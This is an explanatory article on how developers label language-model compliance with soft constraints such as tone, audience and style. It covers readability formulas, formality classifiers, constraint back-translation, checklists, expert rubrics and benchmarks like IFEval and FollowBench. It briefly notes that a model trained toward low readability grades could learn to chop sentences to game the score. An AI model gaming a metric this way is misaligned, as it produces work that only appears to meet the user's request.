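# Labeling compliance with soft constraints such as tone, audience and style

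## Soft constraints and why they need a judge

People who give a language model a task usually add conditions, which researchers call constraints, such as the answer's length, format, tone or audience. To teach models to follow constraints, developers train them on large collections of instructions and responses, many of them synthetic, meaning written by other models. Developers need to know which of these responses complied with their constraints. A short program can check some constraints. For the rest, developers mostly ask another language model, called the judge, to decide whether the response complied.

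A shop's support desk might send a model this request:

> Write to a customer whose parcel is stuck at customs and explain why. Stay under 120 words and include the phrase "we will refund your postage". Keep the tone warm, assume she has never heard of import duty, and write informally.

The word limit and the required phrase are hard constraints because a program can count the words and search for the phrase. The warm tone, the reader with no background and the informal style are soft constraints because checking them requires judging meaning or manner. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a method for checking responses during training, makes the same distinction between simple rules and semantic judgment. *Step-by-Step Mastery* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) divides soft constraints into content, situation and style, and finer taxonomies exist.

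Code fails on the soft constraints because there is nothing definite to check for. A program could search the letter for "sorry" and "thank you", but it would then pass "Sorry, but you should have read our terms. Thank you." Peng and colleagues tested this on pairs of responses in which the worse one broke only hard constraints or only soft ones. Automatically generated programs picked the better response in 60.6% of the hard pairs and 13.2% of the soft pairs. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model used as a judge, picked it in 31.5% of the hard pairs and 48.1% of the soft pairs. Using programs for hard constraints and QwQ for soft ones gave the best overall result, 58.1%.

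Random guessing would get half of such pairs right, so the very low scores probably mean that ties counted as errors. A program that finds nothing to measure gives both responses the same score. The comparison shows that the judge has information the programs lack, but not how often judges err.

### Readability formulas

Programs are cheap and give the same verdict every time, so it is tempting to look for something countable that tends to accompany the soft quality. For reading level the usual proxy is the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, which converts two averages into a US school grade:

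grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Suppose a user asks for an explanation "for a six-year-old", roughly first grade. The sentence "The bond pays a fixed rate, but its price drops when rates rise" has a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 1.3, because it has only thirteen words, each one syllable long. "The elephant ate a banana" scores 7.6, because its five words have nine syllables. A program that accepted anything below grade 2 would reject the sentence about the elephant and accept the one about bonds, which a six-year-old probably wouldn't understand.

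Single sentences are a harsh test of the Flesch-Kincaid score. Ehara (2026), in *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts*, notes that the score is known to be unstable on short texts and that the usual remedy is to score longer ones. Ehara found that as a text grows, its score comes to depend largely on vocabulary. In two standard collections of English, the content words in one half of a document predicted the grade of the other half with correlations of 0.78 and 0.88. The formula may still measure readability, since children's words may well make prose easier. But a 120-word letter gives it few words and sentences to average over.

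The formula's history is another reason for caution with young readers. *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric* (Tanprasert and Kauchak, 2021) traces it to reading tests for pupils in grades 3 to 7. A later team refitted the weights on 531 US Navy personnel. Neither group included six-year-olds. Tanprasert and Kauchak also inserted a period at a random point in every sentence of a text-simplification system's output. The average grade fell from 5.0 to 1.4, although the text had become no simpler. A model trained to produce text with low grades could learn to break up sentences in the same way.

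Readability formulas also agree only weakly with human ratings. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compares formulas and language models with people's ratings of reading ease for 60 summaries of scientific papers. Flesch-Kincaid correlated with the ratings at 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best of the eight formulas, which is based on word familiarity, reached 0.37, and the best language model reached 0.56. Flesch-Kincaid ranked computer-science abstracts for experts as the second most readable of ten sets of science summaries. It also gave a children's summary about wind power a college-graduate grade, above 16, probably because of long words such as "electricity".

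These results apply most directly to the parcel letter's reader with no background, who needs terms explained, because a formula cannot detect an explanation. They apply less to the six-year-old, because Cachola and colleagues exclude age-appropriateness from their conclusions. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) reports a similar ordering over five datasets, with model-based metrics tracking human judgments better than formulas did. The correlations were 0.73 at most, which still leaves plenty of disagreement.

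The formulas do track the intended audience to some extent. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, now an old model, answer "why" questions for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. They scored the answers with Flesch Reading Ease, which uses the same two averages but gives easier texts higher scores. The mean score fell as the intended level rose, as it should, from 53.8 to 45.5 to 34.7. Yet most answers, including those for elementary readers, scored between high-school and college level. Human raters matched GPT-4's answers to the intended reader only about half the time, against 79% for answers that the researchers had collected from the web.

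A developer can use a readability formula to check whether a whole batch of "elementary" texts is too hard. Using it to label individual responses is riskier, though some projects do this. *Classroom AI* (2026) uses a combined readability metric to sort generated answers into six grade levels.

### Word lists and formality classifiers

The simplest check for "formal" is a list of words to avoid. *Does It Capture STEL?* (2021), a framework for testing measures of linguistic style, includes a list of contractions adapted from Wikipedia's style guide, such as "can't" for "cannot". A program with this list will catch every listed contraction, but it will also pass "Blue is my favorite color". *Casual as an Anchor* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives that sentence as one that would count as informal in an official statement. For the parcel letter, which should be informal, the program would require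 contractions instead, and it would accept "We're unable to expedite clearance" because of "We're", despite the otherwise formal wording.

A formality classifier is a model trained on sentences that people have marked or rated for formality, so it can detect much more than contractions. Its labels depend on what those people meant by "formal". Yu and colleagues ran a conventional classifier on about 100,000 "formal" sentences from GYAFC, a standard dataset of informal sentences and their formal rewrites, and it classed 91.1% as formal. They then had GPT-4o re-examine a sample of 1,000 under a stricter definition based on hedging, passive constructions and nouns in place of verbs. Only 98 (9.8%) met that definition.

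Yu and colleagues attribute the gap between 91.1% and 9.8% to how GYAFC's annotators worked. They started from informal sentences and made them more formal, often only by removing slang and fixing grammar, so "formal" in this dataset means "more formal than before". That seems right, but the strict definition is also a choice. Plenty of readers would call a clean, polite sentence formal, and part of the gap is a disagreement about what "formal" means. A developer who labels responses with either instrument adopts its definition, even if the person who wrote the instruction meant something else.

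Classifiers can also lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Dear Sir or Madam, May I introduce the GYAFC Dataset* (2018) reports that the scores of a classifier trained on another collection had a correlation of only 0.38 with human ratings in the new dataset's domains. Retraining on ratings from those domains raised the correlation to 0.56. Classifiers from 2018 are now outdated, but anyone who uses a ready-made classifier to grade customer letters should still test it on customer letters.

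### Where the boundary moves

"Concise" is partly a hard constraint and partly a soft one. A word count is enough to flag a 600-word reply to a yes-or-no question, but it doesn't show whether half the words in an 80-word reply are wasted. Replacing "concise" with "under 80 words" makes the constraint hard, but then a padded 79-word reply passes. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives "do not overexplain" and "write with a funny tone" as examples of instructions whose standard is unclear.

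Compliance with hard constraints can be unclear too. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples tells the model to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the formatting asterisks break an exact text match, although most people would say the model had complied. Zhou and colleagues compute both a strict score and a loose one. The loose score also accepts a response that passes after the program strips bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these. This fixes the bold text problem, but it can also wrongly pass an overlong response, since cutting the first line can bring it under its limit.

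Which constraints count as soft also depends on which programs a team writes. Peng and colleagues have code for length, format and keywords, and they send everything else to the judge. Under that rule, a requirement to respond entirely in German would count as soft, but Zhou and colleagues check the language of a response with a program.

### What the labels are for

A compliance label is the recorded verdict on one response and one constraint. It can be yes or no, a three-way choice or a number. The parcel letter would get five labels, two from programs and three from the judge. Developers use these labels to choose training examples, form preference pairs and compute rewards.

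Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example responses, so the examples need to comply with the constraints. The developer uses the labels to filter them, keeping a letter that passed on all five constraints and dropping one that lectures the customer about tariffs.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one instruction with one marked better. A letter that passed on warmth and a letter that failed could form such a pair. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen reference model. For one pair, the loss that Ren and colleagues write out is

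loss = −log σ( β log [π(better) ÷ π_ref(better)] − β log [π(worse) ÷ π_ref(worse)] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π_ref is the reference model's probability, β is a scaling factor and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the gap in favor of the better response grows.

Ren and colleagues get their pairs by adding constraints to an instruction one at a time. At each step GPT-4o, as judge, compares the new response with the previous winner and picks the one that follows the longer instruction better. It compares the responses as wholes, so there is no record of which constraint decided the choice. In a separate experiment, they also used the winners for supervised fine-tuning.

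In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses during training, and each response receives a numerical reward. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

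Peng and colleagues use GRPO with sixteen responses per prompt. Their program returns 1 if a response meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise, and the judge does the same for the soft constraints as a set. The reward is the average of the two scores. A parcel letter with the right length and phrase but a cold tone would get 0.5. If the judge passed every letter, it would add the same half point to all sixteen, and the model would learn only from the hard constraints.

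### Four benchmarks and their graders

Researchers test the trained models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of instructions with a set method for grading the responses. Four benchmarks recur in work on soft constraints.

The IFEval benchmark (Zhou et al.) has 541 prompts built from 25 types of constraint that a program can check, such as word counts, required keywords, JSON output and a ban on commas. Programs do all the grading, and the results give the share of constraints a model met and the share of prompts on which it met all of them. IFEval doesn't test tone or audience, so a model could score perfectly and still write in the wrong tone for its readers.

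*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark of 820 instructions covering content, situation, style, format, the imitation of examples, and mixtures of these. The instructions get harder by one constraint at a time, up to five. One style item starts with the question of how US states got their names, then requires an answer in the manner of Shakespeare, then adds a touch of humor. Rules grade the closed-ended items. GPT-4 grades the open-ended ones, including all the style items, and is shown each earlier version of the instruction so that it can identify the added constraints. The benchmark's "hard satisfaction rate" is the share of instructions with every constraint met, and its "soft satisfaction rate" is the average share of constraints met. Neither term refers to the distinction between hard and soft constraints.

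*CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 Chinese instructions in ten categories of constraint. Its style category includes tone, formality and audience. Each instruction comes with a checklist of requirements, and GPT-4o grades every item. Two of the benchmark's three scores resemble FollowBench's. On the third, a response passes if it meets all the requirements marked as primary and more than 60% of the secondary ones.

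*INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions, which GPT-4 answers for each response. The style questions cover demands such as a "respectful tone" or "a young audience". A slight deviation counts as a no, and a model's score is the share of questions answered yes. Even after this splitting, some of the simpler instructions contain words such as "helpful", for which Qin and colleagues found it hard to settle on an agreed meaning.

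*MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, relies on programmed rules and describes judging by people or models as costly and difficult to reproduce. Researchers still use both methods together. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports IFEval results, which are checked by code, and adds FollowBench for instructions that code can't verify. The paper uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge, whereas Jiang and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so a difference between the two papers' FollowBench scores may come from the judge as well as from the models being tested.

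## How soft constraints are written into training instructions

In synthetic datasets, a language model usually writes the soft constraints. If it writes a constraint by describing an existing response, the dataset's builders can presume that the response complies. This presumption is a label by construction, meaning that it follows from how they made the data. If the model writes the constraint before there is a response, the builders have no basis for a label until a judge reads one.

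### Adding one constraint at a time

Ren and colleagues start from 1,500 seed instructions, some of which people had typed to chatbots, and add constraints one at a time until each instruction has five. They choose the constraint types at random. The hard constraints come from a fixed list, and GPT-4o writes the soft ones. For style, they give GPT-4o options that include emotional tone, a particular author's manner, humor and deliberate ambiguity. GPT-4o returns the instruction with 10 to 20 extra words and, separately, the constraint it added.

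Attaching all five constraints at once would be simpler, but even a strong model would often miss some. GPT-4 met every constraint in 84.7% of FollowBench's one-constraint instructions and in 61.9% of those with five. Ren and colleagues put its overall satisfaction rate at 74.4%. Newer models have the same trouble with longer lists. *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on instructions with five constraints and on versions of the same instructions with more than fifteen. The share of responses that met all the constraints needing a judge fell from 91.5% to 68.5%.

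Adding constraints gradually doesn't prevent such misses, but it gives the judge a chance to catch them. Let I<sub>k</sub> be the instruction with k constraints, O<sub>k</sub> the response that GPT-4o writes to it, and W<sub>k−1</sub> the winner of the previous round. Then

(W<sub>k</sub>, L<sub>k</sub>) = Judge(I<sub>k</sub>, W<sub>k−1</sub>, O<sub>k</sub>)

The winner W<sub>k</sub> and the loser L<sub>k</sub> form a preference pair for I<sub>k</sub>. This produced 17,043 pairs, including 3,714 with one constraint and 3,148 with five.

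One of Ren and colleagues' examples asks for a short description of quantum physics that includes the terms "wave function" and "superposition state", then adds a final constraint that the text be easy to understand. GPT-4o's new response leaves out "wave function", so the judge prefers the one GPT-4o wrote before the final constraint was added. The choice is reasonable, but a model trained on this pair learns more about keeping a required term than about writing simply. The judge is also instructed to consider helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail after compliance, so any of these can decide a close comparison.

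This method also provides a label by construction, though a weak one. GPT-4o wrote the newest response with the full instruction in view, so one could presume that newer responses are always better. For 100 seed instructions, Ren and colleagues compared both this presumed ranking and the judge's ranking with rankings by human experts. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The presumed ranking scored 0.847 and the judge's 0.862. The share of responses in the same position as in the experts' ranking was 74.3% for the presumed ranking and 79.4% for the judge's. The judge helped, but the order in which GPT-4o wrote the responses was already close to the experts' ranking.

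### Reading constraints off a response

Constraint back-translation starts from an existing response. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, used it to build Crab, a dataset of 13,500 examples. They took instructions with good responses and had Llama 3 70B, an open model, list constraints that each response already met. They then added some of these constraints, usually six to eight, to the instruction.

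Suppose a dataset pairs the request "Write to a customer whose parcel is stuck at customs" with a warm letter that explains import duty. A model might add "Keep the tone warm" and "Assume she has never heard of import duty" to the request. The letter stays the same, and each added constraint is labeled "yes" on the presumption that the letter meets it.

The method can use a less capable model, because describing an existing letter is easier than writing one that meets given constraints. It may also preserve the quality of the responses. Qi and colleagues had Llama respond to 100 instructions with and without their constraints. GPT-4o more often gave the responses written without constraints full marks for qualities such as coherence and engagingness.

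The presumed "yes" label is only as reliable as the model's reading of the response. Qi and colleagues had the same Llama model check each constraint again and dropped those it found unmet. This will catch some errors, but a model that mistakes a stiff letter for a warm one may well repeat the mistake. They also reviewed 50 examples by hand and reported "minimal noise", but gave no error rate. Even if a random sample of 50 had no faults, up to about 6% of the dataset could still be faulty, at 95% confidence.

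In one of their own examples, a user asks for an easy sequence of moves for solving a Rubik's Cube quickly. One constraint requires every word of the response to have at least 15 characters, but the response begins with "One", an obvious error. A script produced that constraint, so the error isn't Llama's. Llama wrote another constraint, that the response should be "suitable for a beginner in speed solving". A beginner couldn't carry out the sequence in the response, because it includes a "J", which isn't a move in standard cube notation. The response still looks suitable, because it has a short numbered breakdown and an encouraging last line. Whether the label should be yes depends on whether the constraint covers only the manner of the explanation or also its usefulness to the beginner.

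Guo and colleagues use a similar method for a newer dataset of about 30,000 instructions, with an average of 13.4 constraints each. A model proposes constraints for each existing response, and a filter removes those the response doesn't meet, leaving 355,751 constraints. Human experts agreed with the filter 90.1% of the time. By their description, however, the experts looked at discarded constraints and judged whether the response really violated them. The figure therefore measures how often the filter was right to discard a constraint, not how many unmet constraints it kept.

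Guo and colleagues then replace the responses, because the old ones may not fit the rewritten instructions. Four models each write a new response, and the same four rank the results. The constraints described the old response, so the new one can't be labeled compliant just because of how the constraints were written. Experts chose the same winner as the models 95.7% of the time, but the best of four responses can still miss a constraint.

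Peng and colleagues built VerInstruct, the dataset for their reinforcement learning experiments, by back-translating 25,000 examples from the same four collections as Crab. They dropped instructions with fewer than two constraints, which left about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. They count 77.7% of the constraints as soft, including all format requirements, because programs can't easily check some of those. The share concerning tone or audience is therefore smaller.

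VerInstruct tags its soft constraints "LLM" instead of storing verdicts on them, so a judge must decide during training whether a response complies. This makes sense for reinforcement learning, because a label on the original response wouldn't apply to the new responses generated in training. The original response is still evidence that a single text can meet all the constraints, provided that Llama interpreted it correctly.

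Back-translation can only find styles that the responses already have. Ordinary chatbot answers are rarely sarcastic or Shakespearean, and Qi and colleagues suggest that this lack of variety explains Crab's weak results on style constraints.

### Drawing constraints from a list of types

Builders who want more sarcasm can ask for it by name. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same lead author as the step-by-step method, supplies a list of 25 types of soft constraint. The example for "tone and emotion" is an angry and sarcastic letter, for "audience-specific" a poem for a six-year-old, and for "authorial style" an imitation of Shakespeare. The list also includes word counts and JSON output, which usually count as hard constraints.

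*LsrIF* (2026) has a very similar list, including the same sarcastic letter and Shakespeare's style. FollowBench also includes prompts for Shakespeare's style, so a good score on FollowBench may reflect practice with a few familiar styles more than an ability to write in any style a user names.

In SEIF, a model called the Instructor adds constraints to a seed instruction, and another model, the Follower, responds. The constraints come without any label, because no response exists when the Instructor writes them. The Instructor is in training too, and its reward for an instruction is

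reward = 1 − (share of constraints that the Follower met)

if the instruction passes a filter for conflicting or invalid constraints, and 0 if it doesn't. The Instructor thus earns more for constraints that the Follower fails. Over the course of training, audience and role constraints became more common and simple requirements on sentences and paragraphs less so. The drawback is that the Follower also "fails" when a constraint is impossible or when the judge makes a mistake. The filter can remove impossible constraints, but it never sees the judge's verdict, so this reward can also favor constraints that the judge tends to mark wrongly.

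### Taking constraints from user requests

Constraints that models invent may not resemble what people ask for. For a separate dataset to train a small judge, Peng and colleagues added requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and from a large instruction dataset. They had Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, list the constraints in each request and sort them into those that simple word rules can check, those that require semantic understanding, and those that are meaningless.

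These constraints also come without labels, because the user stated them before any response existed. For each request, Peng and colleagues took a response from one of six models and had QwQ-32B judge it. Together with newly back-translated examples, this gave them about 130,000 judged responses.

Peng and colleagues told Qwen to list only constraints that the user states explicitly. This keeps it from inventing constraints, but people often imply the tone they want. If a support desk asked for a letter to a customer and added "She's contacted us three times and was in tears on the phone", most human writers would understand that the letter should be gentle. Under the explicit-only rule, the request contains no tone constraint, so a cold letter would get no negative label for tone.

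Constraints can also come from simulated users. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, a teacher model plays the user in conversations designed to be difficult, and several other models take turns as the assistant. A constraint may appear long before the response it governs. In one example, the user mentions a shellfish allergy in the first turn, and a judge later has to decide whether the recommended dishes avoid shellfish. This constraint concerns content, but a user could also mention a reader's age or a preferred tone early on, and a judge that saw only the last message would miss it.

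### Constraints that any answer meets

Many constraints rule out almost nothing. The Rubik's Cube example requires an "informative and helpful" tone and a response in English, but the user asked in English, and chatbots aim to be informative and helpful anyway. Back-translation tends to produce such constraints because the most obvious facts about a response are often true of every response. Qi and colleagues' pipeline generated a language constraint for 94.8% of Crab's examples.

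The label on a vacuous constraint is usually correct, but it carries little information. If a share p of ordinary responses would pass, the information in one yes-or-no label, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If half of all ordinary letters to customers would count as warm, a label for "warm" carries one bit of information. If 95% would count as helpful, a label for "helpful" carries 0.29 bits. Developers can estimate these percentages by having a model respond to the instruction several times without the constraint and asking the judge how many responses meet it anyway.

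Vacuous constraints also inflate scores. Suppose an instruction for a letter about import duty has four vacuous constraints and two real ones: the letter must be warm, and a reader with no background must be able to follow it. A letter that is easy to follow but cold meets five of the six, or 83%, and would pass a filter that keeps everything above 80%. On the real constraints alone, it would score 50%. This affects GRPO less, because GRPO scores each response relative to others for the same instruction, so points that every response earns cancel out.

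*UNSPECIFIC* (2026) describes a more direct remedy. A model writes constraints that two similar articles share, then revises any that a machine-written article also happens to meet. For the parcel letter, this approach might turn "helpful tone" into "write like a neighbor, not a company", which a standard chatbot reply would probably fail to meet. The revised constraint is more informative but leaves more to the judge's interpretation.

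### Constraints that conflict

Constraints drawn from a list, by contrast, may conflict, because no existing response shows that they are compatible. If the Instructor adds "Use an angry, sarcastic tone" to the parcel request, which already asks for warmth, no letter can meet both. A warm letter may be correctly labeled yes for warmth and no for sarcasm, but a developer who keeps only fully compliant letters will have none left. With an accurate judge, Peng and colleagues' all-or-nothing score for soft constraints would be 0 for every letter, so the model would learn nothing about tone.

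In SEIF, the filter is a copy of the Follower that looks for such conflicts. Its verdicts matched human annotations on 79% to 80% of 400 test examples, and removing it lowered the trained model's CFBench score by six points. But Ren and colleagues define conflict narrowly. The filter is supposed to reject only provable contradictions and let everything else through, however difficult. Both examples of conflict they give it involve surface rules, such as writing entirely in lowercase but starting a paragraph with "Agreement".

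Soft constraints often conflict without provably contradicting each other. "Assume she has never heard of import duty" and "Write in the style of a customs regulation" are hard to reconcile, since regulations aren't written for beginners. But a filter for contradictory constraints could still pass the pair, because some regulation might explain its terms. A judge that applied both constraints strictly would probably fail every response, and a lenient one might pass a response that meets neither very well.

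A constraint can also clash with the task. *STAIF* (2026) introduces a dataset in English and one other language, built with a pipeline that checks whether each constraint suits its task and filters out redundant and conflicting constraints as it adds new ones. An "encouraging tone", one of the paper's examples of a soft constraint, makes sense for feedback on a pupil's essay, but the judge has nothing to assess when it is attached to a request for a database query.

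### Wording too vague to label

Suppose the parcel request said only "Use a tone appropriate for the reader". One annotator might expect an apology and sympathy, while another might think a customer waiting for a parcel wants the facts and a delivery date. Both readings are reasonable, so a brisk, factual letter has no correct label. A majority vote among more annotators would mostly show which reading is more popular.

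Some papers avoid the most subjective constraints. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) introduces a benchmark whose only semantic constraints concern topic and tone, such as "a positive tone". The paper describes these as the least subjective and leaves out clarity and fluency, on which people often disagree. Others try to improve the wording. Ren and colleagues tell SEIF's Instructor to make each constraint "atomic, specific, and verifiable", and Peng and colleagues ask for specific and detailed constraints of 10 to 20 words.

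A detailed constraint can still be hard to label. The style constraint in the Rubik's Cube example has five requirements: the response must be clear, concise, informative, helpful and suitable for a beginner. A labeler could pass or fail a response that is clear but long-winded. Even a single requirement can be unclear about how much of the response it covers, since a letter may be warm at the start and cold at the end. *LsrIF* resolves this by instructing human annotators to judge tone and style over the whole response, not by a single word or phrase.

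Precise wording also has drawbacks. "Acknowledge the inconvenience in the first two sentences" is much easier to label than "be warm", but a letter can follow the first instruction and still sound cold. People also write vague requests such as "make it sound nice". A dataset without them has cleaner labels, but it gives the model less training on the kind of instructions it will receive.

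## How an instruction becomes a checklist or rubric

A judge can read the parcel request and the letter and give one overall judgment, or it can answer a separate question about each requirement. A developer who wants a label for every constraint needs the separate questions, and someone has to write them. They are usually written as a checklist, a list of yes-or-no questions for one instruction, with one question, or item, per requirement. A checklist is the simplest kind of rubric. A rubric is any set of grading criteria for a prompt, and it may also include weights or levels.

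### From instruction to questions

Qin and colleagues had experts write the questions for INFOBENCH by hand. One short instruction reads "Make a questionnaire to help hotel guests write hotel reviews". The experts turned it into three questions, which ask whether the text is a questionnaire, whether it is designed for hotel guests, and whether it would help them write reviews. They turned a longer instruction, for ten numbered one-sentence reviews and a two-sentence summary, into eight questions. A second expert checked each set, and the two continued until they agreed that every question was clear and tested one thing. Questions that test only one thing are hard to write even by hand. One of the eight asks whether the summary captures both the overall sentiment and the key points, and a summary could capture only one of these.

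To test the format, three experts graded five models' responses to 50 instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. Qin and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how much the experts agreed on which of two models had done better. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.284 with overall scores and 0.532 with the questions. Some of this gain would appear with any shared list of questions, because the list stops graders from choosing their own criteria, so higher agreement doesn't show that the questions cover what matters.

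Writing questions by hand is too slow for large datasets, so later projects have a model write them. For *XIFBench* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, GPT-4o extracted the requirements from each instruction, and two annotators checked the results for a tenth of the instructions. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) compared 158 items that GPT-4o wrote for INFOBENCH instructions with 116 that people wrote. More than half appeared in both sets. The items that only people wrote were mostly about output format, while GPT-4o's extra items often covered considerations that the instruction didn't state.

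### What a checklist needs

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sets conditions for checklists used in training. Every item must be a yes-or-no question about the response, and a response should be acceptable if and only if every answer is yes.

To meet this last condition, a checklist has to be comprehensive, because a bad response can pass if a requirement is missing. Its items also have to be what Viswanathan and colleagues call natural, meaning that the instruction implies them, or a good response can fail. For the parcel letter, "Does the letter offer a discount?" would be an unnatural item, because a letter can comply fully without offering one.

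They also want each item to be objective, so that a judge or a program can verify it easily, and atomic, so that it covers a single aspect of quality. The five-part style constraint in the Rubik's Cube example is not atomic. They want easy checks because, in reinforcement learning, rewarding a bad response often does more harm than failing to reward a good one.

### Learning from responses that fail

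The direct method of generating a checklist is to show a model the instruction and ask it to write the questions. For the parcel request, a model might write "Is the tone warm?" and "Does the letter suit a reader who has never heard of import duty?" These questions are natural but mostly repeat the instruction, so the judge still has to decide what counts as a failure.

In Viswanathan and colleagues' candidate-based method, four small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, produce responses of varying quality to the instruction. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then uses these responses to write a checklist of all the ways they could fail. Suppose one parcel letter mentions "customs valuation" without explaining it, and another blames the customer for not reading the rules. The checklist could then include the questions "Does the letter explain every customs term it uses?" and "Does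 the letter avoid blaming the customer?"

Viswanathan and colleagues compared the two methods by hand on 50 of INFOBENCH's easier instructions. They also had GPT-4o compare the methods on all 500 INFOBENCH instructions, without telling it which method had produced which checklist.

| | Candidate-based, by hand | Direct, by hand | Candidate-based, GPT-4o | Direct, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 90.0 | 68.0 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
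| Comprehensive | 82.0 | 74.0 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
| Objective | 91.9 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| Natural | 93.9 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
| Judged the better checklist (%) | 56.0 | 38.0 | 51.2 | 40.6 |

The largest difference is in atomicity, 68 against 90 in the manual comparison, but there was almost no difference in GPT-4o's evaluation. The two evaluations also differ on which method is more comprehensive. The manual preference of 56% to 38% is 28 instructions against 19, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o's preference is smaller but covers ten times as many instructions, so it is less likely to be chance. Candidate-based checklists are probably somewhat better, but the reason isn't clear from these figures.

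A more practical test is to train a model with each kind of checklist. Viswanathan and colleagues used both to choose preference pairs for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On FollowBench, the share of instructions with every constraint met was 71.4% before training, 72.8% after training with direct checklists and 75.3% with candidate-based ones. On INFOBENCH, the two methods scored almost the same, at 84.3% and 84.1%, up from 78.1% before training. On IFEval, direct checklists slightly lowered the average score, from 77.3 to 76.9, and candidate-based ones raised it to 78.6. Viswanathan and colleagues caution that slight differences on IFEval are probably noise. FollowBench has 820 instructions, so the 2.5-point gap there could partly be noise too.

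They suggest that candidate-based checklists may help by giving the model more new information. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has already been trained to follow instructions, so a checklist that restates the instruction adds little. If this is right, the choice of candidates matters. In this experiment, the candidates came from models that were about as capable as the trained model or less capable, so their failures were probably similar to its own. A stronger model wouldn't blame the customer, but it might write a letter whose sympathy sounds canned, and a checklist based on cruder failures might have no item for that.

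### Importance weights and WildChecklists

The candidate-based method also gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. If every item simply passes or fails, the weighted score is

score = (sum of the weights of the items that pass) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

One of Viswanathan and colleagues' examples is a user's question about how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service. The first checklist item, whether the response explains this effect, has a weight of 100. The others concern logical flow (90), covering several effects (80), leaving out irrelevant material (75) and being concise (75). A response that failed the first item and passed the rest would score 320 out of 420, or 76%. With equal weights it would score 80%, so the weighting lowers the score of a response that doesn't explain the effect by only about four percentage points.

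This is hard to reconcile with the condition that an acceptable response must pass every item. CFBench's split into primary and secondary requirements is cruder, but it prevents any number of secondary passes from making up for a primary failure. Unnatural items can also get into a checklist, as when the fire-service checklist requires a concise response. The user never asked for one, and someone preparing a training course might want a long response.

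Viswanathan and colleagues used the candidate-based method to build WildChecklists, which has checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat. They excluded conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than two turns. Where a program can verify an item exactly, the dataset includes that program. Every checklist also has one general requirement about relevance and suitable style.

Because these are real requests, many are probably as vague as "make it sound nice". The model that writes the checklist then has to interpret "nice", and the judge scores responses against that interpretation. There are too many checklists for anyone to review them all, so the evidence for their quality is the comparison on INFOBENCH and the results of training.

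### Rubrics written by experts

Human experts wrote all the prompts and rubrics for *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,645 prompts, some of them single messages and others long conversations. The 2025 preprint names the vendor Surge as the supplier of the prompts and rubrics. A rubric has up to 20 criteria, and the average is between six and ten, depending on the type of prompt. The benchmark's types of instruction include tone, character and audience.

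The same expert wrote the prompt and its rubric, and other people then reviewed the rubric over several rounds. Having one person write both helps with soft constraints, because an expert who asks for "a friendly tone" knows what she meant, whereas a model that sees only the prompt has to infer it. In one example, a user asks for song suggestions over three turns. The rubric for the final response covers whether all the songs are family-friendly, whether there are 10 to 15 of them, whether any are by the Beatles and whether any already came up in the conversation. These requirements come from all three turns, and only family-friendliness is clearly soft.

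The experts kept only prompts on which a model had failed. They also avoided ambiguous prompts, so the benchmark is of little help in working out how to write a rubric for an unclear request.

Expert rubrics are also too expensive for large-scale training, so He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model, to write a rubric for a given prompt. They trained it on 20,000 to 30,000 pairs of prompts and expert rubrics, separate from the benchmark, then used it to write rubrics for about 10,000 training prompts.

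To check the generator, He and colleagues had another language model match its criteria by meaning with those of experts on prompts it hadn't trained on. Precision is the share of generated criteria that the experts also wrote, and recall is the share of the experts' criteria that the generator found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Fine-tuning the rubric generator raised its F1 against the experts' criteria from 0.639 to 0.790. If precision and recall are about equal, a ten-item rubric from the trained generator would miss roughly two of the experts' criteria and include two that they didn't write. The extra criteria aren't necessarily wrong, and two experts wouldn't match each other perfectly either. A missing criterion is more serious, because the policy model can violate that requirement without lowering its reward.

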